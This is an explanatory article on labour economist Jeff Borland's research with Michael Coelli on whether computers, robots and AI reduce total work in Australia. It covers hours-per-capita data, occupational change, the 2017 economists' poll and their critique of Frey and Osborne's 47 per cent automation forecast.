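# Jeff Borland on artificial intelligence, generative AI and jobs

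## Who is Jeff Borland, and what has Borland said about AI and jobs?

Jeff Borland is an Australian labour economist who has argued since the mid-2010s, mostly with Michael Coelli, that computers, robots and artificial intelligence (AI) change which jobs people do without reducing the total amount of work. Both work in the economics department of the University of Melbourne, where Borland is Truby Williams Professor. The university's *Prof Jeff Borland* page lists a doctorate from Yale and 185 scholarly works. In *Jeff Borland*, a profile for the Economic Society of Australia, Borland (2019) named labour economics, program evaluation and economic history among his five areas of expertise. His papers in EconPapers' *Details about Jeff Borland* include a 1997 working paper on computer knowledge and earnings, an evaluation of Australia's Work for the Dole scheme, a study of how an 1896 factory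 law affected Victoria's labour market, and work on the player draft in Australian football.

Borland disputes the fear of technological unemployment, which is lasting unemployment that arises because machines do work people used to do. In *The Australian labour market and the digital economy*, Borland and Coelli (2022) described steady change in people's tasks, occupations and skills, but found "no evidence of any reduction in the aggregate amount of work". They also did not find that digital technology had sped up the pace of change.

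Borland explained the reasoning behind this most plainly in an interview for the *Australian Financial Review*. *Robots not taking jobs* (Marin-Guzman, 2016) reported Borland's view that technology creates jobs as fast as it removes them, partly because "people want more stuff". On this view, work would run out only if people stopped wanting more than they have. The article also quoted Peter Corke, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, who used to assure audiences that technology creates as many jobs as it destroys but no longer believed it. By then, concern about job losses had spread to white-collar work such as bookkeeping, law and medicine.

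Borland replied that technologists like Corke were confusing a change in the kinds of jobs that machines take with a change in the total amount of work. Skilled workers had lost out before, too. The weavers of the industrial revolution had trained in a craft and earned more than farm workers. Their example shows that automation of skilled work is old, but not that every later wave will leave the total unchanged. Borland did not claim that it does, and instead speculated "based on the way history's been for the last 250 years".

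### The record from 2015 to 2023

Little of what Borland has published on technology is about AI in particular. The earliest item in the series, *Information technology and the Australian labour market* (Coelli and Borland, 2015), is a chapter in a book on the future workforce from the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a policy institute. Its title refers to information technology (IT), of which AI was at most one part.

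In the best-known paper, *Are Robots Taking Our Jobs?*, Borland and Coelli (2017) treated AI and robotics as the latest in a long line of "computer-based technologies" and tested their combined effect. They called the evidence for claims of radical change "remarkably thin". Much of it, they wrote, consisted of descriptions of new machines, whereas only labour market outcomes can show whether a machine has transformed the labour market. They also argued that a new technology often displaces people whose jobs had seemed secure, and can do so without increasing total job loss. That argument is directly relevant to AI and office work, though in 2017 it was based on earlier technologies.

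Borland also wrote two shorter pieces alone in the same months. In October 2017, Borland summarised a poll of Australian economists that explicitly asked about AI, in *Robots, artificial intelligence and the 'future of work'*. In November, in an article for *The Conversation* titled *Why we are still convinced robots will take our jobs*, Borland (2017) asked why people still believe this prediction despite the evidence against it. Borland suggested that people are biased towards believing that "we live in special times", because they don't know enough history, feel more strongly about events they live through, and perhaps want their own era to be significant. This explains why people might hold a mistaken belief, but the evidence that it is mistaken has to come from labour market data.

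*Behind the headline number*, a 2019 working paper by Coelli and Borland, criticised Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's forecast that nearly half of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The forecast was about computerisation in general.

The February 2022 paper, which Borland and Coelli wrote for a conference of the Australian Bureau of Statistics and the Reserve Bank of Australia, discusses AI the most, but even there mainly as an illustration. The paper defines the digital economy broadly, as developments in IT, and none of its Australian measurements separates AI from other IT. It uses AI to explain how software can take over part of a hiring decision and how a job can change in response to a machine. For example, stock analysts at brokerages now spend more of their time gathering "soft" information and covering companies for which AI-based data are scarce.

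Borland and Coelli were more cautious at the end of that paper than Borland had been in 2016. They wrote that past patterns need not last forever. People now expect machines to replace low-skill or middle-skill labour, but in the nineteenth century machines and low-skill workers together replaced high-skill workers. They advised readers to consider a range of scenarios, give each a rough probability, and revise both the scenarios and the probabilities during each episode of technological change. They still thought the "end of work" debate of the late 2010s had been unproductive at the time, and wished people had thought more about which workers digital technology would displace and how to help them.

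Borland and Coelli published another working paper, *The Australian labour market and IT-enabled technological change*, in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT brought generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images and other content) into wide use. The paper's abstract and keywords mention IT, inequality and the gig economy, but not AI. Its references do include the study of AI and prediction on which the hiring example is based.

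### Tasks, and the three effects on demand for labour

The reasoning in the 2022 paper starts from a model that Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo developed and many labour economists now use. A firm's output depends on a large number of tasks. Workers of various skill levels, or machines, can do each task with differing efficiency, and the firm gives it to whichever is cheapest. If a worker costs *w* an hour and completes *a* units of a task in that time, while a machine costs *r* an hour and completes *b* units, the firm automates the task when *r/b* is less than *w/a*. A better machine raises *b* and a cheaper one lowers *r*, and either change can lead the firm to automate.

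When the balance shifts towards using a machine, the firm needs fewer people for that task, which is called the displacement effect. With digital technology, this effect is largest for routine tasks, which a programmer can write out in full as instructions for a machine. Many middle-skill jobs consist largely of these tasks, so the model predicts job polarisation, in which high-skill and low-skill jobs grow relative to middle-skill jobs.

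Technology can also create new tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines. The resulting increase in demand for labour is called the reinstatement effect. In the productivity effect, automation lowers the firm's costs. If the firm passes at least part of the saving on to customers through lower prices, their real incomes rise, they buy more, and the firm needs more labour to supply them. The change in employment at the firm is the sum of all three effects.

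Borland and Coelli illustrate the model with a 2019 study by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. Hiring involves a prediction task, forecasting how productive each applicant would be, and a decision task, combining the forecasts and judging how best to use them. Machine learning has made AI forecasts more valuable, so software is likely to displace the people who used to assess applicants, but a person still makes the decision. Better forecasts also reduce uncertainty, which may make it worthwhile to take decisions that nobody bothered with before, creating new tasks for people. Displacement is presented as more certain ("likely") than reinstatement ("may").

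They also warned that a hiring algorithm can look neutral and still embed its designers' discriminatory preferences, often in a more hidden way. It can discriminate even if its designers are unbiased, for instance by relying on where applicants live when address correlates closely with race.

An example with invented numbers makes the sum easier to follow. A medical imaging clinic has 100 full-time jobs, and AI takes over the first reading of scans, which 20 people used to do. Clearer readings make it worthwhile to start offering follow-up consultations, which need 5 people. The clinic can now handle the same number of patients with 85 staff. It cuts its fees, the number of patients rises by 20 per cent, and it needs 17 more people (20 per cent of 85).

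| Effect | Change in jobs |
|---|---|
| Displacement | −20 |
| Reinstatement | +5 |
| Productivity | +17 |
| Total | +2 |

The clinic ends with 102 jobs. If it had kept all the saving as profit and left its fees unchanged, it would have ended with 85. Patient numbers must grow by about 18 per cent (15 divided by 85) to restore the original 100 jobs, so the outcome depends on how far prices fall and how strongly customers respond.

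Total employment also depends on spill-overs to other firms, and the 2022 paper describes two kinds. Competitors that do not adopt the technology lose customers and cut staff. Firms in other markets gain, because consumers whose real incomes have risen spend some of the increase there, and this spending tends to go to labour-intensive services. Borland and Coelli point to cleaning, gardening, caring and meals, which households increasingly buy instead of producing for themselves. If a rival of the invented clinic sheds 10 jobs, the local gain of 2 becomes a combined loss of 8, and total employment avoids falling only if new spending supports at least 8 jobs elsewhere.

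The model shows which effects on employment to add up, but it doesn't guarantee that the total will be near zero. Studies of industrial robots that Borland and Coelli review in the same paper found opposite effects on total employment. In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one extra robot per 1,000 workers lowers employment by 0.2 per cent. In Japan, Daisuke Adachi and colleagues found that robots raised total employment, which they attributed to the country's large exports of manufactured goods, because these allowed cheaper production to increase sales greatly. Borland bases his confidence that the total is near zero on Australian data and on history.

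### The October 2017 poll

New tasks keep people in work only if people have the skills to do them, and much of the disagreement in a 2017 poll of economists was about that condition. In the Economic Society of Australia's *Robots, artificial intelligence and the 'future of work'* (2017), 33 economists responded to two propositions that the IGM Economic Experts Panel, which polls prominent American and European economists, had considered a month earlier. One was that rising use of robots and AI would substantially increase the number of Australians unemployed for long periods, "holding labor market institutions and job training fixed". Nineteen economists disagreed (58%), 8 were uncertain (24%) and 6 agreed (18%).

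Borland wrote an overview of the results but is not among the 33 listed respondents, so the majority view does not include a vote from Borland. The respondents' reasons also varied more than the percentages show. James Morley strongly disagreed with the proposition, calling the idea of robots taking white-collar jobs "overblown science fiction". John Quiggin agreed, arguing that existing institutions weaken workers' bargaining power and that employers would probably introduce any technology in a way that reflected this. Deborah Cobb-Clark disagreed with the proposition, which was about long-term unemployment, but thought that robots might leave people without jobs in ways that would not count as unemployment. Paul Frijters made a similar point about hidden unemployment but expected the number of displaced workers to be small.

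American economists were more worried. In the figures Borland reported, 21% disagreed, 29% were uncertain and 38% agreed. Borland did not explain the remaining 12%. The overview attributed the gap partly to the Americans giving more weight to the instruction to hold institutions and training fixed, and perhaps to Australia not having experienced anything like the Great Recession. The two panels were closer on the other proposition, that the gains from robots and AI would be large enough to compensate the workers who lose wages, with 73% of the Australians and 88% of the Americans agreeing. Borland thought most of the Australians who disagreed seemed to doubt that anyone would pay the compensation.

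Commenting on the words about training, Borland wrote that there was "no doubt" that past waves of technology had done so little harm to employment because the workforce had adapted its skills, for example through more education. That history is therefore much less reassuring if a technology changes the skills employers want faster than people can acquire them.

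## Has computer technology reduced work or sped up job change in Australia?

In their 2017 article, Borland and Coelli found no sign in Australian data that the total amount of work had shrunk, or that workers were losing and changing jobs faster than they used to. One or the other would be expected if computers were destroying jobs on the scale that many people feared. Borland and Coelli tested both claims because both were common in Australian writing about the future of work. One writer they quoted thought the era of full-time work was ending. Another accepted that machines had been replacing people since the Industrial Revolution, but thought the pace might now be much faster.

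### The total amount of work

Borland and Coelli measure the amount of work available by hours worked per capita, which is the total hours worked in the country in a year divided by the population. Hours are a better measure than jobs here because splitting one full-time job into two part-time jobs doubles the number of jobs without adding work.

In their 2022 paper, Borland and Coelli tracked hours worked per capita from 1965/66 to 2020/21, both for the whole population and for people aged 15 to 64. Both series rise and fall with the business cycle, but neither shows a long-run decline. Meanwhile, computers and software grew from 0.3 per cent of the net capital stock of machinery and equipment in 1980 to 3.4 per cent in 2000 and 9.4 per cent in 2020. If computers were reducing the total amount of work, hours per capita should have fallen as that share grew, especially after the mid-1990s,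 when the use of IT took off.

This is good evidence that total work did not fall much. It is weaker evidence about the effect of computers, since nobody can observe an Australia without them, as Borland and Coelli acknowledge. Either new tasks and higher spending consistently made up for displacement, or something else did, such as households buying more of their care and meals. If a parent who looked after children at home takes an office job and pays for child care, paid hours rise at both the office and the child care centre without any new technology. In *Technology and the Australian Labour Market*, slides for a Bank of England workshop, Plumb (2018) also points to an ageing population, which has increased employment in health care. Growth of this kind could have hidden a fall in work caused by computers.

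Borland and Coelli cite an international study that comes closer to isolating the effect of technology. David Autor and Anna Salomons examined 28 industries in 19 countries, including Australia, from 1970 to 2007. They found that technological change displaced workers, but cheaper inputs from suppliers and higher final demand more than made up for the loss. This supports Borland and Coelli's preferred explanation, although only for technology in use before 2007.

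### The pace of change

The second claim is about how fast the shares of employment in different occupations or industries shift (the pace of structural change) and how often people leave jobs and start new ones (turnover).

Maré (2019), in *Occupational drift in New Zealand*, uses a standard index for the first of these. For each occupation, take the number of jobs it has at the end of a period and subtract the number it would have had if it had grown at the same rate as total employment. Add up these differences, ignoring minus signs, and divide by total employment at the start:

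index = Σ |*eᵢ,end* − (1 + *G*) × *eᵢ,start*| / *E,start*

Here *eᵢ* is employment in occupation *i*, *E* is total employment and *G* is its growth rate. The index is 0 if every occupation keeps its share and 2 if a completely new set of occupations replaces the old one. Maré did not take the formula from Borland and Coelli, but it illustrates how to measure the amount of change, which any test for acceleration has to compare between one period and the next.

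Borland and Coelli's chapter in *Australia's Future Workforce?* (2015) has a three-occupation example that suits the formula. An economy starts with 400 managers, 400 clerks and 400 personal care workers, and later has 600, 300 and 300. In the version used here, that change is assumed to take ten years, and the numbers for a second decade are invented.

| Occupation | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
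|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 400 | 600 | 700 |
| Clerks | 400 | 300 | 250 |
| Personal care workers | 400 | 300 | 250 |
| Index for the decade | | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Total employment stays at 1,200, so *G* is zero. In the first decade the changes of 200, 100 and 100 add up to 400, which is 0.33 when divided by 1,200. In the second decade they add up to 200, which gives 0.17. Clerks are still losing jobs in the second decade, but the pace of structural change has halved. Borland and Coelli's finding that the pace has not accelerated is therefore consistent with a lot of change, and with some occupations shrinking for decades.

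Maré found that occupational change had slowed over recent decades in New Zealand, the United States and Australia. The Australian result is the least certain, because Maré relied on figures from a government office that had not fully explained its method. The index of occupational change also depends heavily on how statisticians classify jobs. For New Zealand between 1991 and 1996, it is 39 per cent under one set of occupation codes and 23 per cent under another.

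An index of occupation shares cannot measure turnover, because the shares do not change when two managers swap employers. To measure turnover, Borland and Coelli looked at how long people had been in their jobs. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *If robots are coming for our jobs* (2020), the proportion of workers in very long-duration jobs rose from 19.3 per cent in 1982 to 26.7 per cent in 2016. The proportion who had been in their jobs for less than a year fell. In the 2017 article for *The Conversation*, Borland used the same result to argue that workers were not changing jobs any faster.

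At least up to 2016, the job-duration figures contradict the popular claim that young people now face many more job changes than their parents did. They are less informative about workers displaced by machines. An older workforce will have a longer average job duration even if jobs are no more secure, because older workers have had more time to build up years in a job. The figures also cover only people with jobs, so they exclude someone who loses a factory job at 58 and never works again.

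### Which jobs grew and which shrank

The spread of computers did coincide with a large change in the kinds of work people do. In the 2022 paper, Borland and Coelli sorted occupations into four groups and compared their shares of employment in 1986 and 2021. The share in routine manual jobs, such as production workers, machine operators and labourers, fell by 10.9 percentage points. The share in routine cognitive jobs, which are mostly in offices and sales, held steady until the early 2000s and then fell by 5.0 points. The share in non-routine cognitive jobs (managers, professionals and technicians) rose by 12.3 points, and the share in non-routine manual jobs, such as cleaning, security and personal care, rose by 3.6.

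The shift began before computers were common and was steady, apart from a slight acceleration towards non-routine cognitive jobs from the mid-2000s. In *Australia's Future Workforce?*, Borland and Coelli reported that middle-paid occupations' share of employment fell by 19.2 percentage points between 1966 and 2011, including 8.5 points after 1991. The average fall was a little over 0.4 points a year both over the whole period and after 1991. This supports the claim that computers did not speed up structural change, but it also makes it harder to say how much of the change they caused, since a similar trend was under way without them.

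Job polarisation occurred mainly in the 1980s and 1990s, and mainly among men. For women, the more skilled the occupation, the more its share of employment grew.

The share of routine jobs could be falling because routine workers are becoming unemployed, because they are moving to other jobs, or because fewer people are taking up routine work. To find out, Borland, Coelli and Abuzar Ali used a survey that interviews the same people in successive quarters. They put everyone aged 15 to 74 into one of six states: employed in one of the four occupation groups, unemployed, or out of the labour force. They calculated the rate at which people moved from each state to every other state within three months. Applying these rates to the number of people in each state gives the numbers for the next quarter.

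They then asked what would have happened if a particular flow had stayed at its average rate from 1986 to 1989 while the others changed as they actually did. For example, the share of the population in routine manual jobs fell by 4.3 percentage points between 1986 and 2020. If moves between occupation groups had stayed at their earlier rates, 68.8 per cent of that fall, or about 3 percentage points, would not have happened.

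| Occupation group | Change in share of population (points) | Part avoided if moves into and out of employment had kept their old rates | Part avoided if moves between occupation groups had kept their old rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive | +10.0 | 24.5% | 60.7% |
| Routine manual | −4.3 | 16.1% | 68.8% |
| Routine cognitive | −2.3 | 20.9% | 120.0% |
| Non-routine manual | +4.5 | 50.0% | 38.9% |

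The 120 per cent figure means the routine cognitive share would have risen slightly instead of falling. Moves between occupation groups mattered more than moves into and out of employment for every group except non-routine manual jobs.

The details are fairly reassuring about routine workers as a whole, because they did not become more likely to leave employment altogether. They became more likely to move to another kind of job, and fewer people entered routine jobs from outside employment. The shares of employment in routine jobs would have fallen further if people had kept leaving those jobs for unemployment or retirement at the rate of the late 1980s.

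But "another kind of job" could mean cleaning or management, and the calculation does not track people's pay. The fall in routine manual work came mainly from men, who moved to other occupations faster and entered routine manual jobs from outside employment more slowly. The growth in non-routine cognitive work came mainly from women, who became more likely to move into it from other occupations and less likely to leave employment. Borland and Coelli describe these findings as preliminary.

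### The demand for graduates

If digital technology were transforming work at an increasing pace, employers' demand for highly educated workers should probably have accelerated too. Borland and Coelli estimated this demand from census data for 1981 to 2016, using a standard equation:

ln *w* = ((σ − 1)/σ) × ln *A* − (1/σ) × ln *S*

Here *w* is the wage of graduates relative to workers with no education after school, *S* is the relative supply of graduates, and *A* is their relative productivity. The elasticity σ measures how easily employers can substitute one kind of worker for the other. The researcher observes wages and supply, assumes a value for σ, and solves the equation for *A*.

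Suppose the relative supply of graduates rises by 7 per cent and σ is 1.7. If nothing else changed, their relative wage would fall by about 4 per cent (7 divided by 1.7). If it falls by only 2 per cent, employers must have come to value graduates more, and the equation implies that their relative productivity rose by about 5 per cent.

With σ at 1.7, Borland and Coelli found that graduates' relative productivity grew by 2.7 per cent a year up to 1996 and 1.9 per cent a year after that. So technology continued to favour graduates, but less strongly. Borland and Coelli find this puzzling, because the slowdown began just as investment in computers and software took off. One explanation for a similar slowdown in the United States is that investment in IT had weakened, but that does not fit the Australian timing. They speculate that new equipment or different tasks may have made less educated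 workers more productive. The estimate is also indirect, because anything else that affects relative wages, such as a change in the average ability of graduates as universities expand, would show up in the equation as a change in productivity.

### What stable hours can hide

Hours worked depend on how much people want to work as well as on how much employers want to hire. A technology that reduces demand for labour may therefore hold down pay while hours stay about the same. Australian workers' share of national income fell by 7.6 percentage points between 1996–97 and 2020–21. From 2011–12 onwards, output per hour grew by 1.45 per cent a year, while real hourly pay grew by only 0.51 per cent.

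Borland and Coelli are cautious about blaming technology for the fall in labour's share of income. The share tended to fall more in industries where software prices fell further relative to output prices, but the relationship is weak (*p* = 0.075). They found little correlation between the fall in labour's share and the loss of routine jobs, where automation should have had the clearest effect. During the mining boom of the 2000s, real pay rose faster than productivity, but labour's share still fell because the prices of what Australia produced rose much faster than consumer prices.

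Measures based on occupations also miss changes within them. An accountant who used to add up columns and now advises clients is still counted as an accountant. Borland and Coelli note American research that found a substantial shift from routine to non-routine tasks within detailed occupations. A working paper by Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, finds that the pace of skill change has increased across most Australian occupations, particularly technology-intensive ones. People's work can therefore change faster than occupation shares suggest, which is consistent with the finding that those shares are shifting no faster.

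In their January 2023 working paper, Borland and Coelli give more prominence to how the effects of technology differ between workers. They review four outcomes: the total amount of work, the type of work and skills, inequality, and the gig economy, in which people find work through apps and websites. In 2022 the main outcomes were total work, the type of work and labour's share of income, and the gig economy was a case study. The evidence in that case study suggests that gig work had not replaced ordinary employment. A 2019 survey found that 7.1 per cent of Australians had offered to work through a digital platform in the previous year, but only about 0.2 per cent were doing it full-time and relied on it entirely. But pay could be poor. Uber drivers in Sydney earned an average of $23.65 an hour after costs in 2018, about 25 per cent less than the average casual employee in Australia, and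 they had no paid leave or minimum wage.

### What robots did elsewhere

Unlike the Australian totals, studies of industrial robots can compare places that adopted a technology heavily with places that did not. For the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each local area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, since regions that build cars, for example, get more robots. To separate the effect of robots from other American trends, they used robot adoption in the same industries in Europe to predict exposure. One extra robot per 1,000 workers reduced employment by 0.2 per cent and wages by 0.42 per cent. The job losses fell mainly on routine manual workers in manufacturing.

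In Japan, Adachi and colleagues found that the same increase in robots raised employment by 2.2 per cent and hourly wages by 4.1 per cent. But it also reduced hours per worker by 1.9 per cent, so total hours, the measure Borland and Coelli prefer, rose by only about 0.3 per cent. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found no effect on total employment, because growth in services, mainly business services, made up for losses in manufacturing.

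Looking only at firms that buy robots can make robots look better for employment than they are. Most studies find that these firms hire more people overall, but many were already growing before they bought robots, and they take business from competitors. In French manufacturing, Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found that adopting firms expanded, yet a 20-point rise in robot adoption reduced employment in the industry as a whole by 3.2 per cent.

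These results vary so much that fifty years of stable hours in Australia do not guarantee the same outcome from a different technology. Australia provides little evidence about the effects of robots, because it had only 8,016 of them in 2013.

The studies agree more about displaced workers. In Germany, firms that adopted robots kept many of their existing staff, often in more skilled jobs, and adjusted mainly by taking on fewer young people, who went into services instead. But the workers who lost their jobs found it harder to get new ones, and older workers struggled most. In the Netherlands, James Bessen and colleagues followed workers at firms that had a spike in spending on automation of any kind. These workers were 24 per cent more likely to leave their employer and lost an average of 8.2 per cent of their wage income over the next five years. The losses were larger for older and higher-paid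 workers.

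## Why do Borland and Coelli reject forecasts that nearly half of jobs will be automated?

Many warnings of large job losses in the 2010s came from a single study, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. In *Behind the headline number* (2019), Coelli and Borland argued that nobody should rely on this figure. They thought it was based on doubtful judgements about 70 occupations, and that the predictions behind it added nothing to what economists could already explain about later employment.

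### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne used O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation and scores occupations on standard characteristics, such as originality and manual dexterity. They had usable data for 702 occupations. With a group of machine learning researchers, they took the 70 they felt most confident about and labelled each one 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all its tasks, assuming the necessary data existed, and 0 otherwise. They gave a 1 to 37 occupations, including accountants, cashiers and taxi drivers, and a 0 to the other 33, including surgeons, lawyers and economists.

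A statistical model then extended the labels to the remaining occupations. Frey and Osborne had identified three "bottlenecks", which are kinds of work they expected to stay hard to automate: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They chose nine O*NET characteristics to represent them. The model estimated how the labels varied with these characteristics and gave each occupation a score *f*, which it converted into a probability:

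*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a score of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a score of −2 gives 12 per cent. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was at least 70 per cent, and counted all its workers. They put 47 per cent of employment at high risk, 19 per cent at medium risk and 33 per cent at low risk. They described the high-risk jobs as potentially automatable over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two".

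Australian researchers soon applied the American probabilities to Australian occupations. In *Mechanical boon*, a government research paper, Edmonds and Bradley (2015) estimated that 44 per cent of Australian jobs were highly susceptible to automation. They found that this share had been falling as machines replaced the most automatable jobs. Hugh Durrant-Whyte and colleagues wrote a chapter in the same CEDA book as Borland and Coelli's 2015 chapter. Cebulla (2024) reports in *The time-less threat of automation* that they put the figure at 40 per cent and expected the change within 10 to 15 years. Because both estimates use the American probabilities, any errors in the 70 American labels affect them too.

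### The labels

Coelli and Borland's main objection is that the people who labelled the occupations were experts in machine learning but not in the jobs. Frey and Osborne wrote that they worked by "eyeballing" the O*NET descriptions, and they did not explain how they combined different opinions. Accountants are the clearest example. They could be labelled 1, meaning automatable, only if every one of their listed tasks could be automated, and those tasks include interviewing workers, looking for fraud, advising managers and setting up the record-keeping systems that automate other people's work.

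Coelli and Borland added that interpreting information is usually considered beyond AI's abilities. That part of their objection is now much weaker, because language models can interpret documents and draft reports, so the labels may have been more accurate about an accountant's desk work than Coelli and Borland suggested. Their objection to the procedure still holds, because a short description is a poor basis for judging a whole occupation.

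Another problem was that the instruction to assume that the data existed left out much of the work in jobs that depend on gathering information. Thirteen of the occupations labelled automatable were non-routine cognitive ones, and 12 of these have average or above-average O*NET ratings for "getting information". A claims investigator, for example, has to find out what happened before any software can assess the claim.

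Coelli and Borland also suspected that technology experts overestimate the effects of technology, much as surgeons have overestimated the benefits of their operations. The suspicion is reasonable, but they had no direct evidence that these labellers did so.

### What the model adds

Frey and Osborne argued that the model's predictions supported their labels. They fitted the model to half of the 70 occupations, used it to predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Its average AUC was 0.894. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen occupation labelled automatable above a randomly chosen one labelled non-automatable, so guessing would score 0.5.

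A high AUC shows that the labels follow a consistent pattern, but not that they are correct. If the labellers had wrongly marked every office job as automatable, the model could have reproduced the mistake and still scored well. Frey and Osborne themselves noted that the true label for an occupation becomes known only once someone has automated it.

Coelli and Borland found that the predictions also conflict with the theory behind them. If manual dexterity is a bottleneck to automation, occupations that need more of it should have lower probabilities of automation. Instead they have higher ones, as do occupations that need more finger dexterity or involve more work in cramped spaces. Occupations that score higher on the six measures of creative and social work do have lower probabilities, as expected. Coelli and Borland think the odd result arises because jobs that need dexterity tend to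 need less creativity and social skill. When they tried simpler models, the link with manual dexterity weakened but remained positive, so they traced the problem to the labels.

A single bottleneck should also be enough to prevent automation. A plumber may need little originality or persuasion, for example, but the need to reach pipes could still keep the job from being automated. Coelli and Borland doubted that the model could represent this.

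The step from probabilities to jobs depends on where the line for "high risk" falls. Coelli and Borland recalculated the American figure with different cut-offs:

| Cut-off probability | Share of US jobs at high risk |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64.2% |
| 0.70 | 48.2% |
| 0.80 | 42.6% |
| 0.90 | 31.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% |

Nothing in the method justifies 0.7 as the cutoff for high risk. The headline figure also counts every job in a high-risk occupation as replaceable, although new technology more often changes part of a job. It includes only the jobs that technology displaces. Borland and Coelli objected in 2017 that forecasts of this kind leave out the jobs the same technologies create.

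### How the predictions compare with later employment

Coelli and Borland tested only whether employment had grown more slowly in occupations with higher predicted probabilities of automation. They did not test whether 47 per cent of jobs had disappeared, because Frey and Osborne had not claimed that they would. Between 2013 and 2018, employment did grow more slowly in the occupations with higher probabilities. The fitted growth rate was 13.0 per cent for an occupation with a probability of 0 and 6.4 per cent for one with a probability of 1.

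Economists could already predict such differences more simply by sorting occupations into routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive. When Coelli and Borland controlled for these groups, the gap of 6.6 percentage points shrank to 2.7 and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.345). The two approaches overlap heavily. Frey and Osborne's method puts 81 per cent of routine cognitive employment at high risk, but only 12 per cent of non-routine cognitive employment.

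The predictions therefore contained some information, but little of it was new. The older classification also explained little, only about 8 per cent of the variation in growth between occupations. Nearly all its advantage came from office and sales jobs, which grew by about 1 per cent while the other three groups grew by 11 to 12 per cent. Routine manual jobs grew about as fast as non-routine ones, contrary to the theory of routine tasks. Five years is a short test of a forecast about "a decade or two", but some individual predictions were far off. For example, Frey and Osborne's method rated personal care aides as high-risk, and the number of aides rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

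Cebulla ran a similar test for Australia, comparing five indicators of automation risk with changes in employment between the 2011, 2016 and 2021 censuses. The indicators were Frey and Osborne's scores, two indicators from an OECD study by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, a score by Edward Felten and colleagues, and one that Australia's National Skills Commission used. Cebulla examined manufacturing, finance and insurance, IT and professional services, public services, and retail and wholesale.

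| Indicator | What it rates | Sectors where it was significantly related to employment change |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Future automation | None |
| OECD, high risk | Future automation | Finance and insurance |
| OECD, significant change | Future change in the job | None |
| Felten and colleagues | Uses of existing AI | Finance and insurance; IT and professional services |
| National Skills Commission | Automation with current technology | Manufacturing; retail and wholesale; finance and insurance |

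Even where Cebulla found a relationship, employment had often grown in the occupations at higher risk of automation. Manufacturing lost a fifth of its jobs over the decade, but outside management and the professions, the most automatable occupations on the Commission's indicator grew while the least automatable shrank.

This counts against using such scores to forecast job losses, but it does not show that automation is harmless. Cebulla had no data on which employers had automated, and describes Australia as a reluctant innovator. Employers may have automated little, or automated without cutting staff.

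### The 9 per cent estimate

In their 2017 article, Borland and Coelli gave a much lower estimate, that about 9 per cent of Australian workers were at high risk from automation. Ulrich Zierahn helped them apply a method he had developed with Melanie Arntz and Terry Gregory. Arntz and colleagues had also estimated 9 per cent for the United States.

The method uses an international survey in which workers report the tasks they do. It estimates how Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation vary with these tasks and with other characteristics of the worker, then calculates a probability for each person. Suppose one bookkeeper only enters invoices, while another also negotiates with suppliers and trains staff. Frey and Osborne's method gives both the same high probability, but this method gives the second bookkeeper a lower one, perhaps below the cut-off for high risk. If many workers in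 high-risk occupations do a similar mix of tasks, the estimated share of workers at high risk falls sharply.

That is the usual explanation for the lower figure, but by 2019 Coelli and Borland no longer thought it was the main one. The survey data distinguish only 39 broad groups of occupations. If a group contains 50 people in a job with a 0.9 probability of automation and 50 in a job with a probability of 0.3, half of them are above the 0.7 cut-off for high risk. But if the data cannot tell the two jobs apart, everyone gets a probability of about 0.6 and nobody is counted as high risk. Much of the fall from 47 to 9 per cent seems to come from this averaging. The method also starts from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so it cannot correct bad labels. The result is therefore weak evidence that only 9 per cent of jobs are at risk, though it shows how much the answer depends on the method.

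In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) criticised the method behind the 9 per cent figure for including workers' sex, education and income. They wrote that, by its logic, a woman with a PhD who drives a taxi is safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. They also doubted that tasks vary much within an occupation, and Coelli and Borland's later finding partly supports them on this point. They noted that the OECD study, which leaves out demographic variables, put 14 per cent of jobs at high risk and another 32 per cent at a risk of between 50 and 70 per cent. Lowering the cut-off for high risk from 70 to 50 per cent would raise the OECD figure from 14 to 46 per cent.

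### Why the fear persists

Borland attributes the appeal of such forecasts to people's bias towards believing that their own times are special. In the article for The Conversation, Borland cited earlier false alarms as evidence. In the 1960s, US President Lyndon Johnson set up a commission to investigate whether automation was permanently reducing the amount of work. In 1978, the historian Ian Turner predicted that technology would make at least a quarter of Australia's workforce redundant by 1988.

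Borland and Coelli also argued that people have incentives to predict large job losses, in a passage quoted in the blog post *If robots are coming for our jobs*. A book called "The end of work" will outsell one called "Everything is the same". Such predictions can also help charities raise more money, consultants find more clients, and politicians present themselves as the people who spotted the problem.

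Neither the bias nor these incentives make a forecast wrong. A consultant can profit from a warning that turns out to be correct, and people living through a real turning point would also feel that their times were special. The false alarms are better evidence, because they are confident predictions of the same kind that failed. How much they count against a new prediction depends on how similar the new technology is to the old ones.

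### Frey and Osborne's reply

Frey and Osborne say that people have misread their number. They wrote in 2013 that they had made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", since that also depends on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. In 2018 they wrote that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and did not address the pace of automation.

Coelli and Borland accept the distinction between what is technically possible and what will happen. In *Should we believe headlines claiming nearly half of all jobs will be lost*, a 2019 article for The Conversation, they blamed the headlines for leaving it out. But the claim about pace is hard to reconcile with the 2013 paper, which called the probabilities "a rough timeline" and predicted that computers would replace high-probability occupations "relatively soon". Frey also told the New Statesman that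 the estimate was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

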